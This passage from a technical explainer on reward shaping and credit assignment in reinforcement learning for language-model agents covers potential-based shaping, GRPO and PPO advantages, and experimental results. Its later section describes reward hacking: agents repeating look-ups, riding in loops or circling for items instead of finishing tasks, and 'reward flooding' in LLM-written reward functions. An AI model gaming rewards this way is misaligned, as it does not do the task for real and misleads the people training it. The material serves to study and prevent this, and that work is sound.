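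However, partial work sometimes has real value. If a human colleague takes over after the agent has obtained the customer's "yes", the agent has saved that colleague most of the work, and the shop may reasonably prefer the safe route. In that case, partial credit is the right objective rather than the pass rate, and the designer should include it in the task reward $R$. The theorem holds for any $R$, so the designer can still add potential-based shaping.

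The weights then need a justification. A reward of 0.8 for four subgoals makes five confirmed but unwritten exchanges worth as much as four completed ones. That may be about right if someone finishes the exchanges. If nobody does, a customer who has said "yes" and is waiting for a new keyboard may be worse off than one the agent never identified, and the partial credit for confirmation should be zero or even negative.

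### Could some other kind of shaping be safe?

A designer might still hope to find a formula that pays for progress, lets the agent keep the payments, and never changes the best policy. Ng and colleagues showed that no such formula works in every environment. Suppose that $F$ depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and that no Φ exists for which it equals $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Then, as Parr puts the converse in his slides, there is some environment in which adding $F$ changes the optimal policy. (Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless too, but that is a rescaling and not a bonus.)

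The converse doesn't show that a particular bonus does harm in a given environment. For example, suppose an agent receives a one-time bonus of 0.2 for identifying the customer and keeps it. In a shop where every successful exchange begins with identification, and the best policy already identifies every customer, the bonus doesn't change the best policy. In another shop, identification is optional and 10% of customers leave when the agent asks for an email address. An agent that never asks can complete every exchange and earn 1 per customer. An agent that always asks earns 1.2 from each customer who stays and nothing from the rest, an average of 1.08, so the bonus makes always asking the higher-scoring policy even though it loses customers.

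The original proof assumed that any state might lead to any other, but a designer usually knows something about the environment. Jenner and colleagues found that this partial knowledge may not make other bonuses safe. They considered a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, such as jumping across a grid, but doesn't know where the walls are or how reliable the moves will be. Potential-based shaping with a bounded Φ is still the only safe kind of addition, provided that whenever a state could lead to two different next states, the designer can't rule out that the agent controls which one it reaches.

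Someone who knows the exact task can change its rewards in more ways without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, and potential-based shaping is only part of that set. In the extreme case, someone who already knew the optimal policies could safely penalise every action that no optimal policy would take, but would then have little reason to train an agent by trial and error.

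### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem concerns the ranking of policies, but a training run can stop long before it reaches the best one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping rewards that change during training, separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original from the question of whether the shaped problem is easier to solve. The theorem covers only the first question. After the same number of training steps, an agent trained with shaping can have a quite different policy from one trained without it, and that policy can be worse.

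Q-learning, an older algorithm, keeps a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state, and updates the table after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on behaviour as adding Φ to the starting values in the table and leaving the rewards alone. This holds for any rule that chooses actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as the most common rules do. Shaping therefore amounts to changing the agent's initial guess, and learning can be faster or much slower depending on how good that guess is. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions before it first finds the goal.

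Even the potential that is best in theory, which sets Φ(s) to the highest expected return available from state s, can fail. For the exchange with γ = 1, this potential is the best policy's chance of success from s, and the share of subgoals met is only a rough substitute for it. With this potential, every optimal action has a shaped reward of exactly zero on average and every other action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

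Müller and Kudenko gave this potential to a Q-learning agent in a 25-by-25 grid and varied the starting Q-values:

- With every value at 1, untried actions always looked better than tried ones, so the agent had to try everything. It hadn't converged after 100,000 steps.
- With every value at −1, the agent tended to repeat whichever action it happened to try early on, and it also failed to converge.
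- With every value at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable.
- A starting value of 0.01 fixed the instability.

All four agents had the same guarantee about the optimal policy.

Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a step forward. An improvement of δ earns a positive shaping reward only if δ is greater than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$. With γ = 0.95 and Φ = 0.8, the improvement has to exceed 0.042. Five subgoals worth 0.2 each are well above this threshold. But if a designer splits the task into 50 subgoals worth 0.02 each, the agent loses reward for each new subgoal after it has completed about 38% of them. The return over the whole episode is still correct, but an algorithm that weights immediate rewards heavily gets misleading information for most of the task.

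Safe shaping may also have no effect. An algorithm that compares only the total rewards of several attempts still learns nothing when every attempt fails, because safe shaping leaves each failed total at 0. Only an algorithm that uses the rewards at individual steps can benefit from this kind of shaping. To make the totals of failed attempts differ, a designer has to let the agent keep some partial credit, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

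### Changing potentials and converted bonuses

Researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, which is useful when the potential comes from a model that is still learning. If the potential at time $t$ is $\Phi_t$, the shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged is $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$. The terms cancel as before, because the same potential is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves.

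This matters when a language-model judge supplies the potential, since a judge may score the same text differently each time. Suppose γ = 1 and the judge scores a state at 0.4 when the agent arrives, then at 0.6 when the environment requests a new score on the next step. The agent gains 0.4 and loses 0.6, and no other term offsets the difference. If the environment stores the first score and uses it both times, the terms cancel however unreliable the judge is. Bahrpeyma warns of a similar mismatch when a training program replays stored steps and recalculates the arrival value with a newer potential but keeps the old departure value.

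When the potential depends on the action, the shaping rewards add up to a quantity that includes the potential of the agent's first action. The agent chooses that action, so adding the shaping to the reward isn't enough to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that one must remove the potentials from the learned Q-values afterwards to keep this guarantee.

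A designer may also start with an arbitrary bonus, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, and want to make it safe. This has gone wrong before. Forbes and colleagues recount that one published method claimed to convert any reward based on states and actions into potential-based form, until later researchers showed that the conversion could change the optimal policy. They compare several newer approaches:

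- PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation) pays the bonuses during the episode and subtracts all of them on the last step, much as the exchange example takes back the 0.8.
- GRM (generalized reward matching) can subtract each bonus sooner, for instance after a fixed number of steps.
- PIES (policy-invariant explicit shaping) leaves the bonus as it is but shrinks it to zero before training ends. The guarantee then depends on having enough training time left to unlearn any bad habits.

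All three preserve the optimal policies under their stated conditions, but they did poorly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an agent rarely finds any reward without a bonus for exploring. No agent trained with them beat one trained with the unconverted bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Discounting may be part of the problem for PBIM, because with γ = 0.95 the final deduction has to be about 34 to cancel a bonus of 0.2 from a hundred steps earlier.

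Forbes and colleagues propose ADOPS, a method that changes the bonus only when it would make a worse action look better than the best one, or make one of the best actions look worse. The total bonus can then differ between policies, so ADOPS allows some safe rewards that no potential can produce. It did better than the unconverted bonus in the game. This doesn't contradict the converse, because ADOPS requires knowledge of which actions are best under the original reward in the particular task, which a learning agent can only estimate.

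## What per-step rewards do to learning

In the keyboard-and-thermostat episode, the agent's only mistake was to write the exchange before it had the customer's full request. The episode's sparse reward of 0 doesn't identify that mistake, so an algorithm that receives only this reward discourages the good look-ups along with the premature write.

Working out which steps led to the final reward is called the credit-assignment problem. It gets harder as episodes get longer (*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, 2026). Per-step rewards are meant to address this problem, but their effect depends on how the training algorithm uses them.

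Most algorithms convert rewards into an advantage for each action, a number that measures how much better things went than expected. The update makes an action more likely in the situation where it was taken if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

### Comparing attempts at one task

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models, estimates what to expect by running several attempts at the same task. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, give the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts as

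$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the attempt's total reward and std is the standard deviation. Every token the agent wrote in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage. If one of eight attempts at an exchange succeeds, its tokens all get +2.65 and the tokens of the seven failures get −0.38. If the successful agent opened two wrong orders on the way, the tokens for those look-ups get +2.65 too. Training can correct this mistake only over many more groups, in which wrong look-ups also appear in failed attempts.

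If all eight attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the agent. With a success rate of 2%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so most of the computing time goes into episodes that don't change the agent.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 32 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 52% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
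| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 98% | 85% | 52% |

The last row is the same as the first because a group of eight successes is as uninformative as a group of eight failures. The calculation assumes every task is equally hard. If the 2% is an average over tasks, and the agent solves 4% of them half the time and never solves the rest, about 96% of groups have no signal, and running more attempts per task barely helps.

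Graded scores can restore the signal. Suppose all eight attempts at an exchange fail, but two met four subgoals, two met two, and four met only one. Their scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.4. The two best attempts get an advantage of +1.63, the middle two get 0, and the other four get −0.82. The agent becomes more likely to reach confirmation, where it has some chance of completing an exchange.

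In the τ²-bench experiment described earlier, Zhou and colleagues used groups of six. On average, 65% of groups had some variation in reward under the 0/1 outcome, compared with 90% under a graded score. Even when rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, the graded score kept 96% of its benefit over the 0/1 outcome.

A graded score can make GRPO reinforce failed attempts. If seven attempts reach confirmation and then write the wrong exchange, while the eighth stops one subgoal earlier, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38. Reinforcing them is useful only if some later attempt gets further.

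### Why safe shaping cancels out

A designer might hope to get this signal from potential-based shaping, and so keep the guarantee about the best policy. In GRPO it has no effect at all. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, shaping changes an attempt's return from $R_i$ to $R_i - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so the group's mean falls by the same $\Phi(s_0)$ and the standard deviation stays where it was:

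$$\frac{\big(R_i - \Phi(s_0)\big) - \big(\text{mean}(R) - \Phi(s_0)\big)}{\text{std}(R)} = A_i$$

This is true of every group, including those with a mix of successes and failures. If adding "potential-based" shaping to episode totals changes training, something in the implementation doesn't cancel. The most likely cause is a nonzero final potential, which makes the shaping a form of partial credit.

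Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm computes a separate advantage for each step, and even then the help may be temporary. PPO, which trained the agents on the synthetic websites, is the usual example of such an algorithm. It trains a second model, the critic, to predict the return from each point in an episode. At each step, PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the sum of the reward received and the critic's discounted next prediction. An action's advantage is a weighted sum of these differences from that step onward. The difference $l$ steps later has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^l$, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.

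In a hypothetical failed exchange, the agent meets subgoals at steps 2, 3, 5 and 8, then writes the wrong item at step 10. With shaping, it gains 0.2 four times and loses 0.8 at the end. If the critic is new and predicts 0 everywhere, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, identifying the customer at step 2 has an advantage of +0.29, because the nearby gains outweigh the distant loss. Without shaping, its advantage would be 0. The wrong write has an advantage of −0.8, which is also sensible. But getting the customer's "yes" at step 8 has an advantage of −0.45, because the loss is only two steps away.

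With λ = 1, the advantage at each step is minus the potential of the state before it, whatever the agent does next, so it carries no information about which action was better. Once the critic has learned the shaped returns accurately, its predictions are lower by exactly Φ, so the shaping drops out of the advantages for any λ. Shaping PPO therefore gives the critic a head start, much as shaping Q-learning amounts to changing the starting values in its table.

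### One batch of attempts, several ways to give credit

Rewards that don't cancel also raise the problem of where in the episode to assign credit. Zhou and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of credit placement from the benefit of a graded score. For each of the five seeds, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, made six attempts at each of eight retail tasks, and each copy of the model received one GRPO update from that batch.

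One copy learned from the 0/1 outcome. The others learned from a graded score, the share of the required database changes that the agent had made. The "even" version gave every turn the attempt's full advantage, as in ordinary GRPO. The "progress" version gave the advantage only to turns that had moved the database towards the goal, in proportion to how far they moved it. Another version gave that concentrated credit to random turns instead.

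The test used 19 new tasks with four attempts at each. The score is the share of required database field changes that the agent made correctly.

| Training reward | Where the credit went | Test score | Difference from graded, even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.522 | −0.041 |
| 0/1 outcome | Every turn | 0.484 | −0.079 |
| Graded | Every turn | 0.563 | – |
| Graded, three levels | Every turn | 0.560 | −0.003 |
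| Graded | Progress turns | 0.510 | −0.053 |
| Graded | Random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 | −0.052 |

Even credit beat the 0/1 outcome on four of five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.149 for the difference, and beat credit on progress turns on all five. The share of tasks fully completed was also higher with even credit than with credit on progress turns. It rose from 36.7% for the untrained model to 40.3% with even credit, but fell to 34.0% with credit on progress turns.

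Surprisingly, on the four seeds with both versions, placing credit on random turns scored 0.014 higher than progress credit. The interval around that difference runs from −0.07 to +0.10, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage for either. But if progress credit had failed because it picked slightly wrong turns, random placement should have done worse. This suggests that the trouble came from putting the credit on so few turns, whichever turns they were.

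### Why look-ups earn no credit

Zhou and colleagues explain the result with a ratio they call verifier information density:

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

Success depends on a chain of $C$ steps, and the verifier can check $k$ of them for correctness. In the retail tasks, $C$ is between 5 and 8 and $k$ is 1, so the density, $k/C$, is between 0.12 and 0.20.

Progress credit reinforces only the final write, because look-ups leave the database unchanged. The agent still needs the look-ups to make that write. In every successful attempt the researchers traced, the order and item numbers in the final write came from earlier look-ups, typically five of them. About 95% of these identifiers appeared nowhere in the customer's instructions.

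A verifier that only compares states therefore can't have a $V_d$ higher than the share of necessary steps that write something, unless someone supplies the right answers for the look-ups or a model judges them. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, checks the state of its simulated systems after every turn instead of once at the end, but the check still covers only about two of the five or six steps in a chain, for a density of about 0.4.

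One experiment directly varied the share of steps the verifier exposed, using a toy environment with a chain of decisions in which each counted only if all the earlier ones were right. Concentrating credit on the exposed steps did worse than spreading it evenly until the verifier exposed about 81% of the chain. For chains of 4 to 10 steps, this crossover stayed between 75% and 91%.

In the exchange example, a database comparison has a density of one in five. The five-subgoal rubric should have a much higher density because it also covers tool calls and messages. But it's not clear that a real model would benefit. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with credit for look-ups known to be correct, concentrating the credit still worked no better than spreading it evenly. They treat these results as only suggestive because they used four seeds and trained and tested the versions in separate sessions.

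The comparison on τ²-bench also has a flaw that a later experiment fixes. Even credit gives each turn the full advantage, while progress credit divides one advantage among the chosen turns, so an eight-turn attempt carries eight times as much credit in the even version. The researchers limited the overall size of every update, which helps, but doesn't make the totals equal. On BFCL they therefore trained ToolACE-2-8B, a model from the Llama family, with the total held constant and 20 seeds. Compared with spreading the credit over all turns,

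- putting it on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 points,
- putting it on the roughly three turns that the checker could see lowered it by 1.7 points, and
- putting it on every tool call raised it by 1.0 point, which is within the noise.

Ordinary GRPO, which doesn't divide the advantage, scored another 3.3 points above the equal-total version. So the amount of credit and the way it was spread each had their own effect. This is much stronger evidence than the five seeds on τ²-bench.

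### What a single update can't settle

Zhou and colleagues stopped after one update because each copy of the model would then collect its own attempts, and a difference between two copies could come from the data instead of how credit was assigned. The experiment therefore measures only the direction of the first update, while real training runs take hundreds of updates.

The finding that the 0/1 outcome reward made the model worse needs the most caution. It doesn't mean that long runs on binary rewards end below where they started, and many don't. The cap on update size may also have contributed to the decline. It was active in every version, so the binary version took a full-sized step even when fewer of its groups contained any signal.

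The measurements are noisy, too. Retesting the same four trained models changed their scores by −0.04 to +0.16, which is as large as the effects in the table. The researchers tested competing versions in the same session to cancel shared noise, but chance still affects each version's score over its own 76 test attempts.

The effect also requires a model that is already good enough. Qwen3-4B finished the chain of look-ups in only 24% of attempts, compared with about 70% for the 14B model, and changing how credit was assigned made no measurable difference for the smaller model. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 2% of the retail tasks, so there were almost no groups to learn from, roughly as calculated above. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the graded score had too few intermediate values to distinguish the versions.

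### Rewards for each turn of a search

Other researchers report that step-level credit works well over full training runs. Wei and colleagues compared a final reward alone with two ways of adding intermediate rewards. One merges them into the episode total, and the other assigns each to the turn that produced it. These two versions have the same return, so comparing them isolates the effect of where the rewards are placed.

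They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on trivia questions, with one turn to search Wikipedia and one to answer. The intermediate rewards were for a working search call and for results that contained the answer. In the per-turn version, the search turn's advantage combined its own reward, compared with other searches for the same question, and the advantage of the final answer:

$$A_{\text{search}} = A^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\,A^{\text{outcome}}$$

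The agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones 50.1% of the time with per-turn rewards, 33.5% with merged rewards and 0% with only an outcome reward. The 0% is a poor baseline because the model had stopped calling the search tool. In the paper's larger experiment, outcome-only GRPO averaged 35.1% across seven question sets.

The GRPO method is also hard to extend to longer tasks. To compare actions at a given turn, it needs several attempts that continue from the same point, so the number of episodes multiplies with each turn. With groups of eight, a two-turn task requires 8 episodes and a five-turn task requires 4,096.

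PPO doesn't have this problem, because the critic supplies the comparison. In the larger experiment, agents could take up to four turns, and a language-model judge scored each turn. Agents trained with per-turn rewards averaged 44.7% across the seven sets, compared with 43.2% for those trained on the outcome alone and 42.9% for those trained on merged rewards. The gain was much smaller than in the two-turn task. Some of it may come from formatting, because a badly formatted answer can't score, and the per-turn agent followed the required format 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the outcome-only agent.

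The same paper contains a result that looks a lot like the failure on τ²-bench. When the researchers split each episode into separate turns and trained on each turn's own reward, the average fell to 29.3%. The agents earned high intermediate rewards and gave worse answers. (Splitting the episodes also hurt when the only reward was the outcome, which gave 33.5%, so the reward isn't the whole cause.)

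Wei and colleagues also report that per-turn PPO had the highest success rate on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their puzzles have one box, so the intermediate reward for placing a box arrives with the reward for winning. Before that, the agent receives only formatting rewards and a small penalty for each unfinished step.

### Step rewards learned from whole attempts

Writing a reward for each turn takes work, and iStar, a method from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoids it. The method trains a second language model alongside the agent. After each batch, the researchers pair better attempts with worse ones, using only the final outcomes, and train the second model to make the better attempts more probable. The reward for an action $a_t$ is then

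$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi(a_t)$ is the probability that the second model gives the action, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)$ is the probability under the agent's previous version. An action that is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones should get a positive reward. iStar rescales these rewards across the whole group of attempts and adds the result to the ordinary advantage for the episode's outcome.

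The main tests of iStar used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. On WebShop, the simulated store, the success rate was 86.5% with iStar and 77.4% with the outcome reward alone. On a visual version of Sokoban, the rates were 91.7% and 86.3%, respectively. These figures average the best validation result of each run over three seeds. In SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations, scores on the hard scenarios rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these as gains of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 10.

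A test with one seed suggests that rewards work better per step than per episode or per token. Adding the learned rewards to the episode totals raised WebShop success from 76.6% to 81.3%, and using them at each step raised it to 89.1%. Giving every token a separate reward resulted in 82.0% success.

iStar still depends on having some successes to learn from. A group of eight failures contains no success to pair with a failure. The second model can score the steps in such a group using what it learned from other tasks, but if successes are rare everywhere, it has little to go on.

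An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), called the method OPRL and claimed that its step rewards were potential-based shaping and so preserved the best policies. The argument fails because potential-based rewards add up to the same amount however the agent behaves, while the step rewards in the paper's formula add up to a measure of how good the whole attempt was, plus some other terms. If the rewards were potential-based, merging them into the totals would have changed nothing. The main text of the 2026 version claims only that the method learns a step-by-step reward from comparisons between attempts.

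### Dividing up the final reward

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, start from the final reward and learn how to divide it. Their agent first imitates expert episodes, then makes ten attempts at each task. A second model, the progress estimator, gives every step a contribution $c_t$, and training pushes the contributions in each attempt to add up to its final reward. The agent then trains with PPO on

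$$r_t = c_t + 0.5\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 if not.

The motivation is the weight $(\gamma\lambda)^l$ in PPO. If γλ is 0.95 and the critic has learned nothing useful, an action 30 steps before the end gets only about a fifth of the weight that the last action gets. Rewards along the way reach early actions sooner. (Setting both γ and λ to 1 removes the decay as well, at the cost of noisier advantages.)

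On unseen tasks in ALFWorld, the household text game, a small Llama model succeeded 79.1% of the time with these rewards and 73.9% with plain PPO. Imitation alone reached 73.1%, so the outcome reward added very little. The method's biggest gain over PPO, about 25%, came on tasks of 25 to 29 steps, but it did worse than PPO on tasks of under five steps. It also reached 64.1% on WebShop and 53.4% on VirtualHome, another household simulator, each just over a point above the next-best method.

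It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from assigning credit correctly. The agent reached 77.6% on ALFWorld with the bonus for executable actions but no progress estimator, and also 77.6% with the estimator but no bonus. A reward that does not depend on the goal was therefore enough for most of the improvement.

### Do the findings conflict?

The progress version on τ²-bench gave each turn credit only for what changed on that turn, while the three successful methods also credit earlier turns for later results. PPO passes later rewards back to earlier steps through the critic and the weighted sum. The two-turn GRPO method adds the outcome advantage to the search turn, and iStar adds it to every step. In all three, a look-up that leads to a correct exchange gets some credit even if its own reward is zero.

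Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation on BFCL with Qwen3-8B. They gave each turn credit for all the progress from that turn onwards, which is the standard way to handle delayed rewards. This scored highest of the eight versions they compared, 4.5 points above crediting only the checker-visible turns and 2.5 points above spreading credit evenly, though with five seeds the second difference could easily be chance. The harm therefore seems to come from giving early steps no credit for later success, which is a choice in the training algorithm rather than a property of per-step rewards.

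The successful methods also add information. A judge can recognise a good search, and a learned estimator can find that a certain look-up tends to precede success. The progress version on τ²-bench drew its information only from the database. *T2SPO* (2026), a more recent example, adds information by estimating each step's progress from past successful attempts. It keeps the task-level reward and reports higher success than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop.

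Training length explains another apparent contradiction. Outcome-only GRPO made a model slightly worse after one update on τ²-bench, but in the iStar experiments it raised WebShop success from 21.5% to 80.1% over a full run. Different tasks and models could also explain some of the difference, but the WebShop result shows that sparse reward isn't harmful in general.

Results still conflict on whether it matters which steps are rewarded. Wei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that the same intermediate rewards worked better when assigned to individual steps than when added to the episode total, which suggests that it does. On τ²-bench and BFCL, however, rewarding random steps worked as well as rewarding progress steps. Neither of the papers reporting gains tests this in its main experiments by shuffling the step rewards within each episode and training again. If the shuffled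 rewards work as well as the real ones, the gain came from the size or spread of the credit.

Wang and colleagues came closest to that check. They replaced their learned rewards with random numbers between 0 and 1, and separately with equal shares of the final reward, and neither beat plain PPO. But random numbers in that range average 0.5 per step, so they also reward the agent for taking more steps, which shuffled rewards wouldn't do in the same way. The equal shares are a fairer test, and they count against the idea that any even spread will help. They still differ from the even credit on τ²-bench, where every turn got the same *advantage*. With equal *rewards*, PPO has less reward still to come at each successive step.

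In the exchange environment, the effect of the five 0.2 rewards depends on the algorithm. Ordinary GRPO uses only their total, so they act as partial credit spread over every turn, the version that did best on τ²-bench. If the algorithm credits each step with its own reward and all later ones, identifying the customer at step 2 receives 1.0 in a perfect episode and the final write receives 0.2. If it credits each step with only its own reward, opening the order receives 0.2 even if the exchange never happens.

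## How per-step rewards are gamed, and what prevents it

Suppose the designer of the exchange environment wants the agent to check its facts, and adds a reward of 0.05 for every database look-up. A correct exchange still earns 1, and an episode can last 50 steps. An agent can earn 2.5 without exchanging anything by opening the same order 50 times.

An agent that does the job properly earns less than half of the 2.5 available from 50 look-ups. If an exchange takes ten steps and four of them are look-ups, the total is 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2, and the episode ends there. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With γ = 0.95, the 50 look-ups are worth 0.92 and the exchange is worth about 0.8.

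The agent can also do both by opening the order 40 more times than it needs to and then completing the exchange in the last ten steps, for a total of 3.2. Six of those ten steps aren't look-ups, so the agent gives up 0.3 in look-up rewards when it attempts the exchange. The attempt raises its expected total only if the exchange succeeds more than 30% of the time. This reward therefore produces an agent that completes easy tasks slowly and never serves the customer on hard ones.

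This is possible because the agent can repeat the look-up, each repetition uses only a step, and the reward comes whether or not the exchange succeeds. If the environment rewards only the first look-up of the order, the 50 look-ups earn 0.05 in total. They earn nothing if every step carries a 0.05 penalty, or if the environment rewards look-ups only after a correct exchange.

Making the reward smaller is a weaker fix. With a limit of 50 steps, any look-up reward above 0.02 can add up to more than the reward of 1 for success. If someone later raises the limit to 500 steps, that threshold falls to 0.002, so a previously harmless reward can become exploitable without anyone editing it. The problem is worse early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. If it completes 2% of exchanges, the success reward averages 0.02 per attempt, which is less than the reward for a single look-up.

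### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while teaching an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) reports that the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever.

Harutyunyan and colleagues rebuilt the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. One agent received a reward only for reaching the goal, while another also received 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes, the second agent got worse at reaching the goal because it learned to keep collecting the extra reward without getting there.

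The arithmetic is similar to that of the look-ups. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortest route, about 40 moves, earns about 33 in extra rewards, while stepping right and left forever earns about 50. Unless the reward for reaching the goal is more than about 25, the agent does better by never reaching it. When the researchers converted the same advice into potential-based form, the agent learned faster than it did without advice.

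A repeatable reward does less damage when the task is to keep going. In another experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart and earned extra reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The unconverted reward caused much less trouble here, since an agent that collects it for a long time is also keeping the pole up. It still distorted the task slightly, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would earn nothing extra.

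In 2016, OpenAI described another famous case, from a boat-racing game. As Yang and colleagues retell it, the agent received rewards for collecting items and for winning the race. It circled a small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished.

The bicycle and boat environments need different fixes. Riding away from the goal undoes progress, so the bicycle environment can subtract reward for the lost progress, just as the synthetic shop took back the reward for the mouse when the agent removed it from the cart. The boat can't undo collecting an item, so there is no lost progress to subtract, but its environment can reward each item only once.

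The choice of repair matters when an agent makes progress and then undoes it. An agent that puts the right mouse in the cart, takes it out and leaves the site keeps 0.2 if the environment gives the reward once and never subtracts it, but ends with 0 if the environment subtracts the reward when the mouse is removed.

Rewarding a step only once also requires defining what counts as a repeat. If the exchange environment gives the reward once for each order that the agent opens, the agent can open 50 different orders and earn 2.5 again. The environment should reward opening only the correct order, so it has to store which order that is and whether it has already given the reward.

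Neither repair stops an agent from collecting the easy rewards and quitting before the difficult part. In the earlier example of a safe route and a risky route, the environment rewarded each subgoal only once, but the agent could still score higher by never completing an exchange.

### Reward functions written by language models

Some researchers now ask a language model to write the reward function, and the model can make the same mistake as the bicycle's designers. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small puzzles in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. In one puzzle, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent was a separate program from the language model and was trained with PPO.

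One of the generated functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forwards. The agent learned to walk in circles, and it got a high total reward but solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The researchers call this reward flooding, because frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. The language model's prompt included an instruction to use one-time bonuses and avoid continuous rewards, but that alone didn't prevent the problem.

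The researchers gave each reward function a small memory that lasts for one episode. With it, a function can record that the agent has already picked up the key and refuse to pay for it again. They also built a repair loop:

1. The agent trains for 500 episodes on the generated reward.
2. A program checks the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it reports reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it reports that the added rewards are too weak.
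3. The language model receives its old code, the results and the report, and writes a new version. This can happen up to three times.
4. The agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

Without any added rewards, the agent solved DoorKey-8×8 in 2.3% of its last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds. With the language model's first reward function, the average was 58.3%, but the standard deviation was 47 points, so most runs ended near 0% or 100%. After the repair loop revised the function, the average rose to 97.6%. A reward function written by a person reached 100%, so on this puzzle the loop saved a person the work of writing one but didn't improve the result.

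The result was different in KeyCorridor, which also requires the agent to find a key. The repaired functions averaged 86.7% there, compared with 29.2% for the human-written one. Some of their runs did badly, including one that reached only 19%.

The researchers also tested which part of the feedback helped. Each row below adds something to what the language model received before rewriting its code:

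| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus a diagnosis of this run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the list of common failures accounts for most of the improvement. The diagnosis may have helped further, but with ten seeds the last two rows aren't statistically distinguishable for either puzzle. A warning about common reward failures may therefore be nearly as useful as a system that detects the specific failure that occurred.

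The automatic check for reward hacking also raised false alarms. In a smaller test with three seeds, removing it increased the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. High reward with low success can indicate an exploit, but it also occurs when an agent has learned to fetch the key and hasn't yet learned the rest of the task. Rewriting the reward at that point can discard a reward function that was working.

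The language model also failed in ways other than writing exploitable rewards. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 of the reward functions that had gone through repair. They blamed flooding for 23 and a misunderstanding of the environment for 17, such as confusing the numbers that stand for the agent's actions. Misunderstandings were more common in MiniGrid, and flooding in simulated robot tasks. In FourRooms, a puzzle about crossing several rooms, every kind of added reward, including the one written by a person, did worse than no added reward. The researchers suspect that the intermediate rewards interfered with exploration.

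### An agent that kept running tests

A small student project at Stanford University in 2026 shows a similar failure in code repair. The agent was a network of about 7,000 parameters that directed a language model whose weights never changed. At each step, the network chose among eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a new test, running the tests or stopping. The episode ended when the network chose to stop or after 20 steps.

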